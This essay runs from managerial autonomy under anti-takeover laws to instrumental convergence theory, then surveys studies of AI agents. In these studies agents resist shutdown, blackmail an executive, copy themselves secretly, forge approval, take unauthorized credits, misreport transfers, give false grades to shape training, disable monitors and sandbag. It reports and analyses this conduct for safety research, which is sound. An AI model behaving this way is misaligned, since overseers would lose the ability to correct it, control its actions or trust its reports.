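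Other forms of protection are harder to account for. Every state that passed a business combination law, except Delaware and Texas, already had another modern anti-takeover law or passed one at the same time. Many companies also had defenses of their own. The best known is the poison pill, which gives every shareholder except the raider rights that dilute the raider's stake, making a takeover extremely expensive. In a 2015 draft, Karpoff and Wittry looked only at companies that already had some defense of their own and found that business combination laws had no significant effect on any of seven measures, including profitability, investment and debt.

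Across all companies, the laws at first seemed to affect all seven measures. After Karpoff and Wittry adjusted for other laws, court decisions and companies that had lobbied for protection, three effects remained. Protected companies' assets grew about 4 percentage points a year more slowly, their overheads rose by about 1 percent of assets, and their debts rose by about 2 percent of assets. Slower growth and higher overheads fit the quiet life and the larger head offices. Higher debt doesn't fit a wish for security, because lenders can interfere with a company that struggles to repay them. Gormley and Matsa had found a rise in cash, but Karpoff and Wittry's estimate pointed to a fall before the adjustments and showed no reliable change after them.

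Karpoff and Wittry could not repeat the tests on plant openings and closures because they did not have the census records, and they did not test acquisitions. Gormley and Matsa had already made some of the adjustments that Karpoff and Wittry recommended, including leaving out companies that had lobbied, and reported that their results held.

Baker (2025) is more skeptical in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*. He began with the argument, made by legal scholars such as John Coates, that a board can adopt a poison pill in a day, so even a company without one has what lawyers call a "shadow pill". Delaware's highest court approved poison pills in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. If the scholars are right, the law gave Delaware managers almost no new protection.

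Baker then reproduced Karpoff and Wittry's results and tested whether the changes began after the laws passed, as they should if the laws caused them. Often the protected companies had already been diverging from the others, or the estimated change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Baker also corrected a problem that arises when states pass laws in different years. Suppose each law cuts a company's investment by 1 percent in the first year and by another 1 percent every year after that. In 1988, Delaware companies would cut investment by 1 percent because of their new law, and New York companies would cut it by another 1 percent because of their old one, so comparing them would show no effect. Baker therefore stopped using companies already under a law as a comparison group. This could have revealed effects that earlier studies had missed, but he found little sign of any from business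 combination laws. Laws that explicitly authorized poison pills seemed to raise debt and overheads, but these effects were no longer statistically significant in his last and most careful test. He reissued the paper in November 2025 as *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, with the same conclusion.

Economists still study the laws. *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) uses the poison pill laws instead, on the grounds that they made a board's right to use a pill more certain, but it is mainly about how protection affects a company's value. Fich, Harford and Yore, in *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms*, propose that protection encourages a quiet life at some companies and benefits shareholders at many others, which could explain why the average effects are so unclear.

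Baker's result may mean that managers gained freedom and carried on as before, which would suggest that fear of a takeover had not kept them from doing anything they wanted. It may instead mean that they gained no freedom, in which case we cannot learn from the laws what managers would do with it. The argument about the shadow pill supports the second reading, at least for Delaware. Baker did not test the findings on plant openings and acquisitions, which matter most for Galbraith, but they come from the same laws and may have the same problems.

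### Growth, security and autonomy

Of Galbraith's claims, the one about growth has the least support here. None of these studies found that protected companies increased their sales or built more plants, and the only growth effect that remained after Karpoff and Wittry's adjustments was a decline. Acquisitions were concentrated among companies at real risk of bankruptcy. If the laws had no effect, these results would no longer count against his claim about growth, but they wouldn't support it either.

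Gormley and Matsa provide some support for the idea that shielded managers sought security. They tested which companies made the purchases, which is more informative than a simple average. But the question is not settled, because the results on debt and cash conflict. The evidence is also much more about chief executives with money and careers at stake than about the engineers and market researchers Galbraith had in mind.

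The best evidence that managers want autonomy is how these laws passed, and it holds even if the laws had no effect. Karpoff and Wittry listed at least 46 companies that promoted 49 anti-takeover laws in 23 states, usually after an actual or rumored bid. Greyhound's executives practically wrote Arizona's law. On July 28, 1987, Mesa Petroleum announced plans to buy a $15 million stake in Boeing, and within two weeks the Washington legislature met in special session and passed a business combination law. Executives under threat clearly wanted protection from outsiders, but they would have wanted it to keep their jobs even if they didn't need independence to make good decisions.

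How managers use autonomy is less certain. The plant records suggest that they pay their staff more, enlarge the head office and put off difficult decisions. Granick's Soviet managers similarly used their freedom to resist new products. Productivity fell at the protected plants, although Galbraith thought specialists needed independence to do complicated work well.

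## A chess-playing robot: deriving self-protection and resource-seeking from any goal

The executives who lobbied for anti-takeover laws had salaries and careers to protect. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that a machine with neither would also protect itself, given almost any goal. He presented the argument at a conference in 2008. Another speaker there, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. In the version of Omohundro's talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk* (2009), he answered that chess robots could be harmful too.

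### What the robot would do to win more games

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, worked through the example of a robot whose one final goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot is an expected-utility maximizer, so it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, as measured by that goal. Saying that the robot "wants" something means only that it chooses in this way, whether or not it feels anything.

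Suppose the robot expects to win 10 games this evening and 990 more over the following years, but a roboticist plans to unplug it at midnight. It can play until then and win its 10 games, or it can spend the evening trying to block access to the plug. If blocking has an even chance of success, it gives the robot an average of 495 wins, so the robot tries it. It would do so even if the chance were only 2 percent. But if it had no games to play after midnight, it would play its 10 games and let the roboticist unplug it. Survival is an instrumental goal for this robot, which it pursues only while there are more games to win.

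Omohundro added that if the roboticist keeps trying, the robot has a reason to stop him permanently. Nothing in its goal counts against murder.

The robot would also defend the goal itself. If someone offers to reprogram it to enjoy checkers as well, it might expect 500 wins at chess and 500 at checkers instead of 1,000 at chess. The two outcomes are equally good under the new goal, but the robot decides using its current goal, which counts only chess wins, so it refuses. One exception Omohundro described is a system facing destruction, which would accept a change that preserved some of its original goals. So the chess robot would take up checkers if it would otherwise be scrapped, since 500 wins at chess are better than none.

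The robot would have a reason to seek resources because it runs on computers and could use money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro concluded that it would have a reason to break into other people's computers and rob banks. It would also improve its own program, because a better search method takes effort to develop only once but helps in every later game.

Self-improvement may conflict with defending the goal. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments about catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), cites the legal scholar Peter Salib's point that an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. If a chess robot rewrites itself into a much better player, the new version might prefer checkers. If the robot can't rule that out, it has a reason not to rewrite itself.

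An ordinary chess program does none of these things. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that such a program searches only among chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside the game, so more computing power would not make it think about plugs. This is true of a chess program on a phone, but Omohundro's robot knows that it has a plug and chooses among physical actions as well as chess moves. The objection limits his argument to agents that plan in the wider world, which a machine can be very good at chess without doing.

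Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. He later reduced each to one sentence in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). For resources, his argument is that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more resources. The argument is hard to deny in this form, but it leaves out what you would have to give up to get them.

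### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) starts from his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any person might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. So we can't predict what it will do by asking what a very intelligent person would care about. Bostrom thought we could still predict some of its instrumental goals, and he listed five.

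| Instrumental goal on Bostrom's list | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal | Copies with the same goal could do the work |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its goal will go on pursuing it | Others will deal only with an agent that adopts goals they trust |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better knowledge and reasoning lead to better decisions | The knowledge would never change a decision |
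| Better technology | The agent can do more with what it has | Development costs more than the technology is worth |
| Resources | Most projects need matter, energy or money | Getting them costs more than they add |

Bostrom considered goal-content integrity more basic than survival for software. If a thousand copies of a program all have the goal of winning at chess, deleting one hardly affects the chance of achieving that goal, but changing the goal in all of them would defeat it. Survival seems more basic to people because most of us value our own survival for its own sake.

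He also disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, he pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one helps most people achieve most of their goals by keeping them out of trouble.

Bostrom argued that because certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway.

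Gallow answers the objection that a superintelligent machine could get rich with hardly any effort by arguing that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want. Assuming that the costs will be low for such a machine therefore means assuming something about its goals, which Bostrom's argument was supposed to do without.

### Three times in four

A small example shows how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. A robot comes to a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it stays on and can later choose to play chess, count sand or paint fences. We don't know how much the robot values these four outcomes, so we assign each a random value between 0 and 1.

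Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, and three of them lie to the right. A robot that always heads for the highest-valued outcome will therefore go right three times in four.

The robot has no special liking for survival. One time in four it values being off most and goes left. The prediction comes entirely from the number of outcomes on each side. The robot would be equally likely to go either way if going right led only to painting fences, and it would go right 99 times in 100 if that led to a choice among 99 outcomes.

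Going right may also have a drawback, such as a struggle with the roboticist. If the drawback lowers the value of going right by 0.1 on the same scale, the robot goes right about 65 percent of the time. This falls to about half the time if the reduction is 0.25, and to about 27 percent if it is 0.5. The three choices on the right are as useful to the robot as before, but it becomes less willing to accept the drawback as it grows, which illustrates Gallow's objection.

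### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems. It used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. The model has a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. The optimal policy earns the most total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

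Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they imagined an agent in a certain state and asked how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions. Let V be the most reward the agent can get from that state onward, R the reward for being there now, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. Then

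power = the average of (V − R) × (1 − γ)/γ over the possible reward functions.

The formula subtracts R, the current state's reward, because the agent can't change where it already is. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total over the whole future into something like a reward per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a robot that can only be off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while a robot that can choose among three permanent outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

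The fork example assumed that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which nobody knows to be true of real AI systems. Turner and colleagues avoided this assumption by taking any reward function and rearranging which states get which rewards. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 9 for being off and 5, 2 and 0 for the other three outcomes, so it would choose to be off. These four rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 9 goes to an outcome in which the robot stays on. When Turner and colleagues wrote that "most" reward functions favor an action, they meant that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the action as favor the alternative.

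They proved that if one action makes available a copy of every future that another action does, and perhaps more, then most reward functions favor the first action, provided the agent can't reach those futures another way. This holds however patient the agent is. But the futures have to match almost perfectly, and they seldom do in realistic environments.

Their result about shutdown applies much more widely, but only to an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent will not stay permanently in a given state if it can reach others. It may still pass through that state, as a robot might stop briefly in the middle of a room. But a robot that enters the "off" state can never leave, so under most reward functions it has to avoid that state altogether.

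Turner and colleagues illustrated this with Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player around a maze. They kept the rules of movement but discarded the score, so that any arrangement of the maze might carry any reward. Most reward functions still favored running away from the ghosts, though few resemble the real score, because a player who dies is stuck on the "game over" screen and can no longer reach thousands of other situations.

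Patience matters because an agent that cares only about its next step has no reason to prefer a room with three exits to a room with one.

A robot's best choice can also be the one that gives it less power. Suppose a robot can take a direct road to two towns, or a detour from which it can reach the same two towns and a third. The detour gives it more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But two times in three the best town is one of the two on the direct road, so the robot usually skips the detour. Turner and colleagues included a case like this to show that their theorems are not true by definition.

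Turner and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their results. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe everything that matters. The theorems also give equal weight to every rearrangement of rewards, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues expected very patient agents to gather resources at the expense of others, but offered this as a conjecture.

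### Does a random agent want to survive?

Gallow tested Bostrom's list by taking the orthogonality thesis literally. He imagined a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, so nobody has reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another. He then asked which of its choices one could predict with better than even odds.

If the agent makes a single decision and no later ones, one can predict very little, because it is as likely to prefer either of any two options. But with three or more options, Gallow found a bias toward those that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can have chess for certain, fences for certain, or a coin toss between counting sand and being off. The value of the coin toss is the average of two random values, which is less often extreme than a single random value. If the values follow a bell curve, the agent picks the coin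 toss about 30 percent of the time and each of the certain options about 35 percent of the time.

Gallow also found a bias toward keeping one's desires. Suppose a robot that keeps its present desires can later choose either chess or checkers, while a robot that lets someone change them will choose checkers. The robot may care whether it gets checkers with its old desires or its new ones, so there are three possible outcomes. It can reach two of them only by keeping its desires, so it will keep them two times in three.

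Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject even this item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent that drops a goal is not irrational, because it can pursue the goal until the change and afterward no longer has that goal to neglect. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter replied that AI systems may well judge the whole future by their current values, roughly as people do. The chess robot does, since its goal is to win as many games as possible over its lifetime. Agreeing to a change of goal would therefore be a bad choice by the goal it has when it agrees.

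The third bias is toward options that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers the agent a different prize every day, and the game ends when it accepts one. On the first day the agent will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be better than all the others. The same reasoning applies at the robot's fork.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias toward survival. In his counterexample, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing allows more choices later, so an agent with random desires will probably play. He also found no general bias toward gaining resources, developing technology or becoming more intelligent.

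Gallow's counterexample is ingenious, but it works only because the safe option leaves the agent alive with nothing more to decide, which is rarely true of survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that a destroyed agent can have no further effect on the world, while a surviving one can usually bring about much the same future by doing nothing and has other options as well. Gallow could reply that an agent might care whether it is destroyed or merely idle, but an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one as the other, so its other options still make survival the more likely choice. Gallow is right that rationality doesn't favor survival as such, but Omohundro never claimed that it does. He argued that the robot would protect itself so that it could win more games.

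Bales and colleagues object more generally that engineers don't pick an AI's goals at random from all possible goals, so what matters is whether survival and resources help with the goals that real systems end up with. This objection applies equally to Gallow's negative results and to any positive results that depend on random goals.

Another of his warnings is harder to answer. An agent may be more likely to resist shutdown than to do any other particular thing, yet still not be likely to resist it. Similarly, people who have to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

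### When nobody can say which option gives more power

Tarsney tried to preserve what was right in the idea of convergence. He thinks of an agent's power as the range of futures it can bring about, including uncertain ones such as a 70 percent chance of winning a game. If one option offers everything another does and something more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If that option also makes the agent better at bringing about any future it might want, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even run some risk to get it.

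Information fits this account because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it and act as it would have before. Such information therefore never removes an option.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. Tarsney compared how useful the veto and the boost are to an agent that is content with every outcome but one, and to an agent that cares about only one outcome.

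| Agent | Chance of satisfaction with the veto | Chance of satisfaction with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent chooses the veto if it is easy to please and the boost if it is hard to please. Without knowing which kind of agent it is, one can't predict its choice from which option is more powerful. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options by power can avoid this problem without some information about the agent's goals.

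He also distinguishes having power from having power over others. If several friends order a pizza together, and each would happily accept any topping another suggested, then each of them has complete power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

Tarsney himself gives the best reply to the ranking problem. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, so absolute power would serve it at least as well as either the veto or the boost, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, and if a future AI had a good chance of getting it, the gaps in the ranking would hardly matter. They matter much more if AI systems have many rivals of similar strength, because then no one can hope to control everything and trying is dangerous. The case for power-seeking is therefore most convincing for extremely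 capable systems and rather weak for ordinary ones.

Tarsney adds that we don't need to be very confident that the first superintelligent agent will seek power to worry about it. A 50 percent chance would be more than enough.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate. "Goal realization" is the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power. "Catastrophic goal pursuit" is the claim that they are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Warnings that AI will disempower humanity depend on the third claim, but most of the arguments establish only the first.

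Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he wants to be paid each month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to take over the world, and he thinks this is partly because the idea doesn't appeal to most people.

He has two objections to the way Turner and colleagues count reward functions. Suppose engineers replace the "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions will favor going there. Either this is a remarkably easy way to make AI safe, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, in which case it can't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

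His other objection concerns the rearranged rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two values, he would be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of arrangements that favor a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. In the same way, the number of reward functions that favor resisting shutdown is weak evidence about an AI trained toward particular values.

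Both objections are persuasive against predictions that rest on counting alone. They weaken Omohundro's argument much less, because it starts from a particular goal. The chess robot would ignore Dreamland, however large it was, because nobody plays chess there. It would also have just as good a reason to guard its plug if every other possible goal favored shutdown. If developers train systems to win games, make money or finish long projects, one can ask directly whether staying in operation helps with those goals, and it usually does.

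Thorstad's bank robbery example is a better objection to Omohundro, since the robot is dangerous only because it cares about nothing except chess. Omohundro agreed that designers should add goals that make such a system considerate of others. Thorstad thinks modern training will probably do this well enough, because language models already understand human morality. But under the orthogonality thesis, a system could understand morality perfectly and still give it too little weight.

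An agent with a modest goal might still seek more resources. In another note to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. Thorstad can fairly reply that even a small concern for other people would give it a reason to stop.

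The more the agent stands to gain, the larger that concern has to be. Suppose designers teach the chess robot to treat serious harm to people as equal to losing 10,000 games. It will not rob a bank to pay for a tutor who might bring it 50 more wins. But if it could win a million more games by taking over enough computers, that penalty would no longer stop it. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping", and thinks nobody has given good reason to expect it. The danger is greatest for a system with a real chance of near-absolute power. If such a system had behaved well when it had little to gain, that would be weak evidence that its scruples were strong enough.

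## AI agents under test: self-preservation, resources and running a business

Researchers can now put real systems in a position similar to that of Omohundro's imaginary chess robot. They mostly test language models, programs that learn to write and reason from enormous amounts of text. A language model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools such as email, files or a bank account and gives it a job. Unlike the chess robot, it has no single final goal that anyone can look up. It acquires tendencies in training and then gets a task from its prompt, the written instructions for the job. A good test has to distinguish between three possible reasons why such an agent protects itself: it is following an instruction in the prompt, protecting itself helps with the task, or it is repeating something it learned in training.

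### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the study *Agentic Misalignment*. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), the study placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated firm, each with an ordinary business task and access to the firm's email. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and that he was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown.

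Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic also tried versions with no threat to the model and no conflict between its task and the firm's plans, and the models almost never blackmailed anyone. So the threat, the conflict or both together prompted the blackmail. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, but the researchers had built the threat, the secret and the lack of alternatives into the scenario. Anthropic had not seen the same behavior in actual use.

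The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero for blackmail on the test. For some models, that score is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, which suggests that some of its good behavior depended on that recognition.

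Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail was largely a kind of role-play. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations, with no examples of agents using tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like an AI character in one, probably because its training data included a lot of science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. An agent working out how best to complete its task would have no reason to act differently under another name.

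They also trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. This is good evidence that the models had learned a script, though the training may also have changed what they valued. Blackmail is still harmful when the model is playing a role, because the executive receives the same email.

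### Switching a model off in the middle of a task

According to Chin, the research group Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs when the instructions did not tell it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did.

That drop suggests that a model that resists shutdown may only be trying to finish its task. If it has to solve a set of problems and learns that it will be switched off halfway through, it may treat the shutdown as another obstacle. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda raised this possibility in 2025, and Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko agree in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) that ambiguous instructions can explain much of the resistance.

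Unclear instructions can't easily explain all of the resistance to shutdown. In October 2025 Palisade reported results with clearer instructions, which told models to put allowing the shutdown ahead of everything else. Resistance fell in most models, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90 percent of the time. Palisade suggested that training might be responsible, because models that earn rewards for correct answers to math and coding problems may learn to get around obstacles. On this account, the model keeps itself running only to finish the task, which is close to what Omohundro described.

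Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again. Wanting to finish the task doesn't explain this well, because the math problems are the same whether or not the model will run again. The result might reflect something like a wish to survive, but the models might also have been role-playing, since stories about machines facing shutdown are common.

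*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes another test, by Migliarini and colleagues, in which a model judges whether an organization should replace one piece of software with another. The model is the existing software in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. If it calls the costs of switching serious in the first version but dismisses the same costs in the second, it is favoring whichever system it takes itself to be. Unclear instructions wouldn't explain that bias, but role-play could, because each version gives the model a part to play.

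### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

To avoid dramatic or ambiguous scenarios, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven routine computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules normally forbade. In one task, the agent had to submit analyses before the firm retired the virtual machine it was working on, and could interfere with the shutdown controls to keep the machine usable. In another, it had a budget shortfall and could take credits from a different team without approval. Each model did eight versions of each task three times, making 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent.

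The rates for the eight versions follow from the counts and differences in the paper.

| Version of the tasks | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but someone is monitoring the agent | 2.9% |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 6.7% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 1.4% |
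| Rules permit the shortcut, and it is useful | 8.1% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, but the official procedure can't finish the task | 17.6% |

Agents almost never took a shortcut that didn't help with the task, even when they were allowed to, and they took forbidden shortcuts most often when nothing else would work. This is what one would expect if agents took shortcuts because they were useful. Dramatic stakes made no difference, which counts against role-play as the explanation here. Vague rules raised the rate, but they can't explain the last row, where the rules were clear.

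The overall figure of 5.1 percent slightly overstates disobedience, because the rules permitted the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. All ten models had the same tasks and incentives, so the developers' training mattered a great deal, and a theory based only on incentives would not account for it.

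In most cases the agent tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when that stalled. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users. An agent that keeps a machine running long enough to submit its work protects the machine for the sake of that work, just as the chess robot resists being unplugged so that it can play more games.

One transcript from Lynch and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. In a simulation, Gemini acted as an independent software agent with instructions to comply gracefully with any shutdown, and its operator asked it to wrap up its work. Gemini first backed up its own memory in public. When the operator asked it to take the backup down, it secretly made another copy. The instructions were clear, and the remaining work did not require a backup. But the researchers wrote the scenario to look for misbehavior,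 modeled it on a real incident, and gave no figure for how often Gemini behaved this way.

How much these tests prove depends on how closely they resemble real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points toward the behavior but has serious flaws. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for predicting what models would do outside the laboratory. Agents have shown self-preservation without being asked to, but nearly always when they had an assigned task and researchers had set up the situation to make survival useful.

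### Protecting values from training

Omohundro's robot refused to let anyone add checkers to its goals. Lynch and colleagues tested something similar by having models grade other models. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds, because the work involved mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. The grader had to say whether the model had followed the instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

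The researchers then varied how the answers would be used. In the standard version, a "no" would help train future models to stop refusing. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74 percent. In a reversed version, a "yes" would have that effect, and their error rates fell to 17 and 3 percent. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both versions, so the graders were giving false answers at least partly because of how true ones would affect future models.

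Ambiguity had some influence here too. Some graders counted refusing a harmful request as following the developer's deeper instructions. A stricter definition that ruled out this reading cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 86 to 7 percent, though the model then often declined to answer, which Anthropic allows. When the researchers kept the original definition but added an explicit option to decline, the Claude graders mostly declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still answered wrongly 27 percent of the time. With the consequences reversed, no Claude grader answered wrongly more than about 3 percent of the time. The definition was equally loose in both cases, so it can't explain that gap.

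Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong answers, between 1 and 14 percent in the standard version. This may be weak evidence about those models, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important and did not look for equivalents for the other models.

It is also unclear whose goals the graders were protecting. They were told that the answers would train a Claude model, but not whether that model was the grader itself. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 referred to future versions of itself, while elsewhere it just objected to making an AI more willing to do harm. "Goal-content integrity" means preserving one's own goals, so it is a poor name for objections to harm in general.

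The term fits better when a model thinks of its successors as itself. A LessWrong post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, notes that models sometimes act with later versions in mind, and sometimes describe those versions as their future selves. Of the goals on Bostrom's list, protecting one's values from change has the best evidence that it can arise even when it serves no assigned task. The graders defended refusals without being told to, but the values they defended came from their training, much of which Anthropic had designed to make models refuse such requests.

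### Taking resources

The office tasks provide most of the evidence on resources. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 scaled down some services, was still 500 credits short and took the credits from another team. It noted that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. In one version of the task, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorized transfer as approved by finance, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that a false report doesn't prove deliberate deception.

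These agents took what the task needed and showed no sign of gathering more for later use. But the test was unlikely to reveal hoarding, because each task ended once the agent had met its objective, and extra credits would then have been worthless. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, had a reason to keep gathering resources because there were always more games to win.

The incentive was also easy to outweigh. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, using only the versions in which the official procedure couldn't finish the task, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4, even though the credits were just as useful as before. Giving the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck also cut it to 4. The agents thus sought resources without being told to, but only to finish an assigned job, and most models followed the rules in most runs.

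### Acting against the people in charge

An assigned goal can make agents much more likely to resist oversight. In tests that Chin describes, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it. In about 5 percent of runs, o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it, compared with under 1 percent without the strong wording. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* also found that the goals in the prompt strongly affected how often GPT-5 deceived people. For example, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to stop people from removing abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

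*SchemeArena* (2026) varied the possible causes of scheming separately and found that an explicit long-term goal mattered most. With such a goal and no added pressure or oversight, four older models schemed in 74 to 81 percent of runs. Some scheming also occurred without a goal, pressure or an instruction to scheme. But these results mostly show how models behave when the prompt tells them to care about one thing above all, a setup deliberately close to that of the chess robot.

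Agents can also defy their superiors over something they object to. Lynch and colleagues had models run an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory. In the scenario, the agent had protested that the experiment would take away another model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and Grok 4.3 in 3, and both told the team. Only one other model interfered secretly, in a single run.

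An agent that overrules one decision isn't necessarily seeking lasting independence, just as an employee who blocks a project on moral grounds may willingly take orders the rest of the year. Autonomy for its own sake is the goal with the weakest evidence. The clearest case of an agent protecting its own freedom is another single transcript in the same study. Gemini was working on a company's computer security when it read that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy. It then made unauthorized changes, forged its manager's approval, and deleted files after learning that such changes could cost it access. Because the study deliberately searched for failures, this transcript shows that such behavior can happen but not how often it does.

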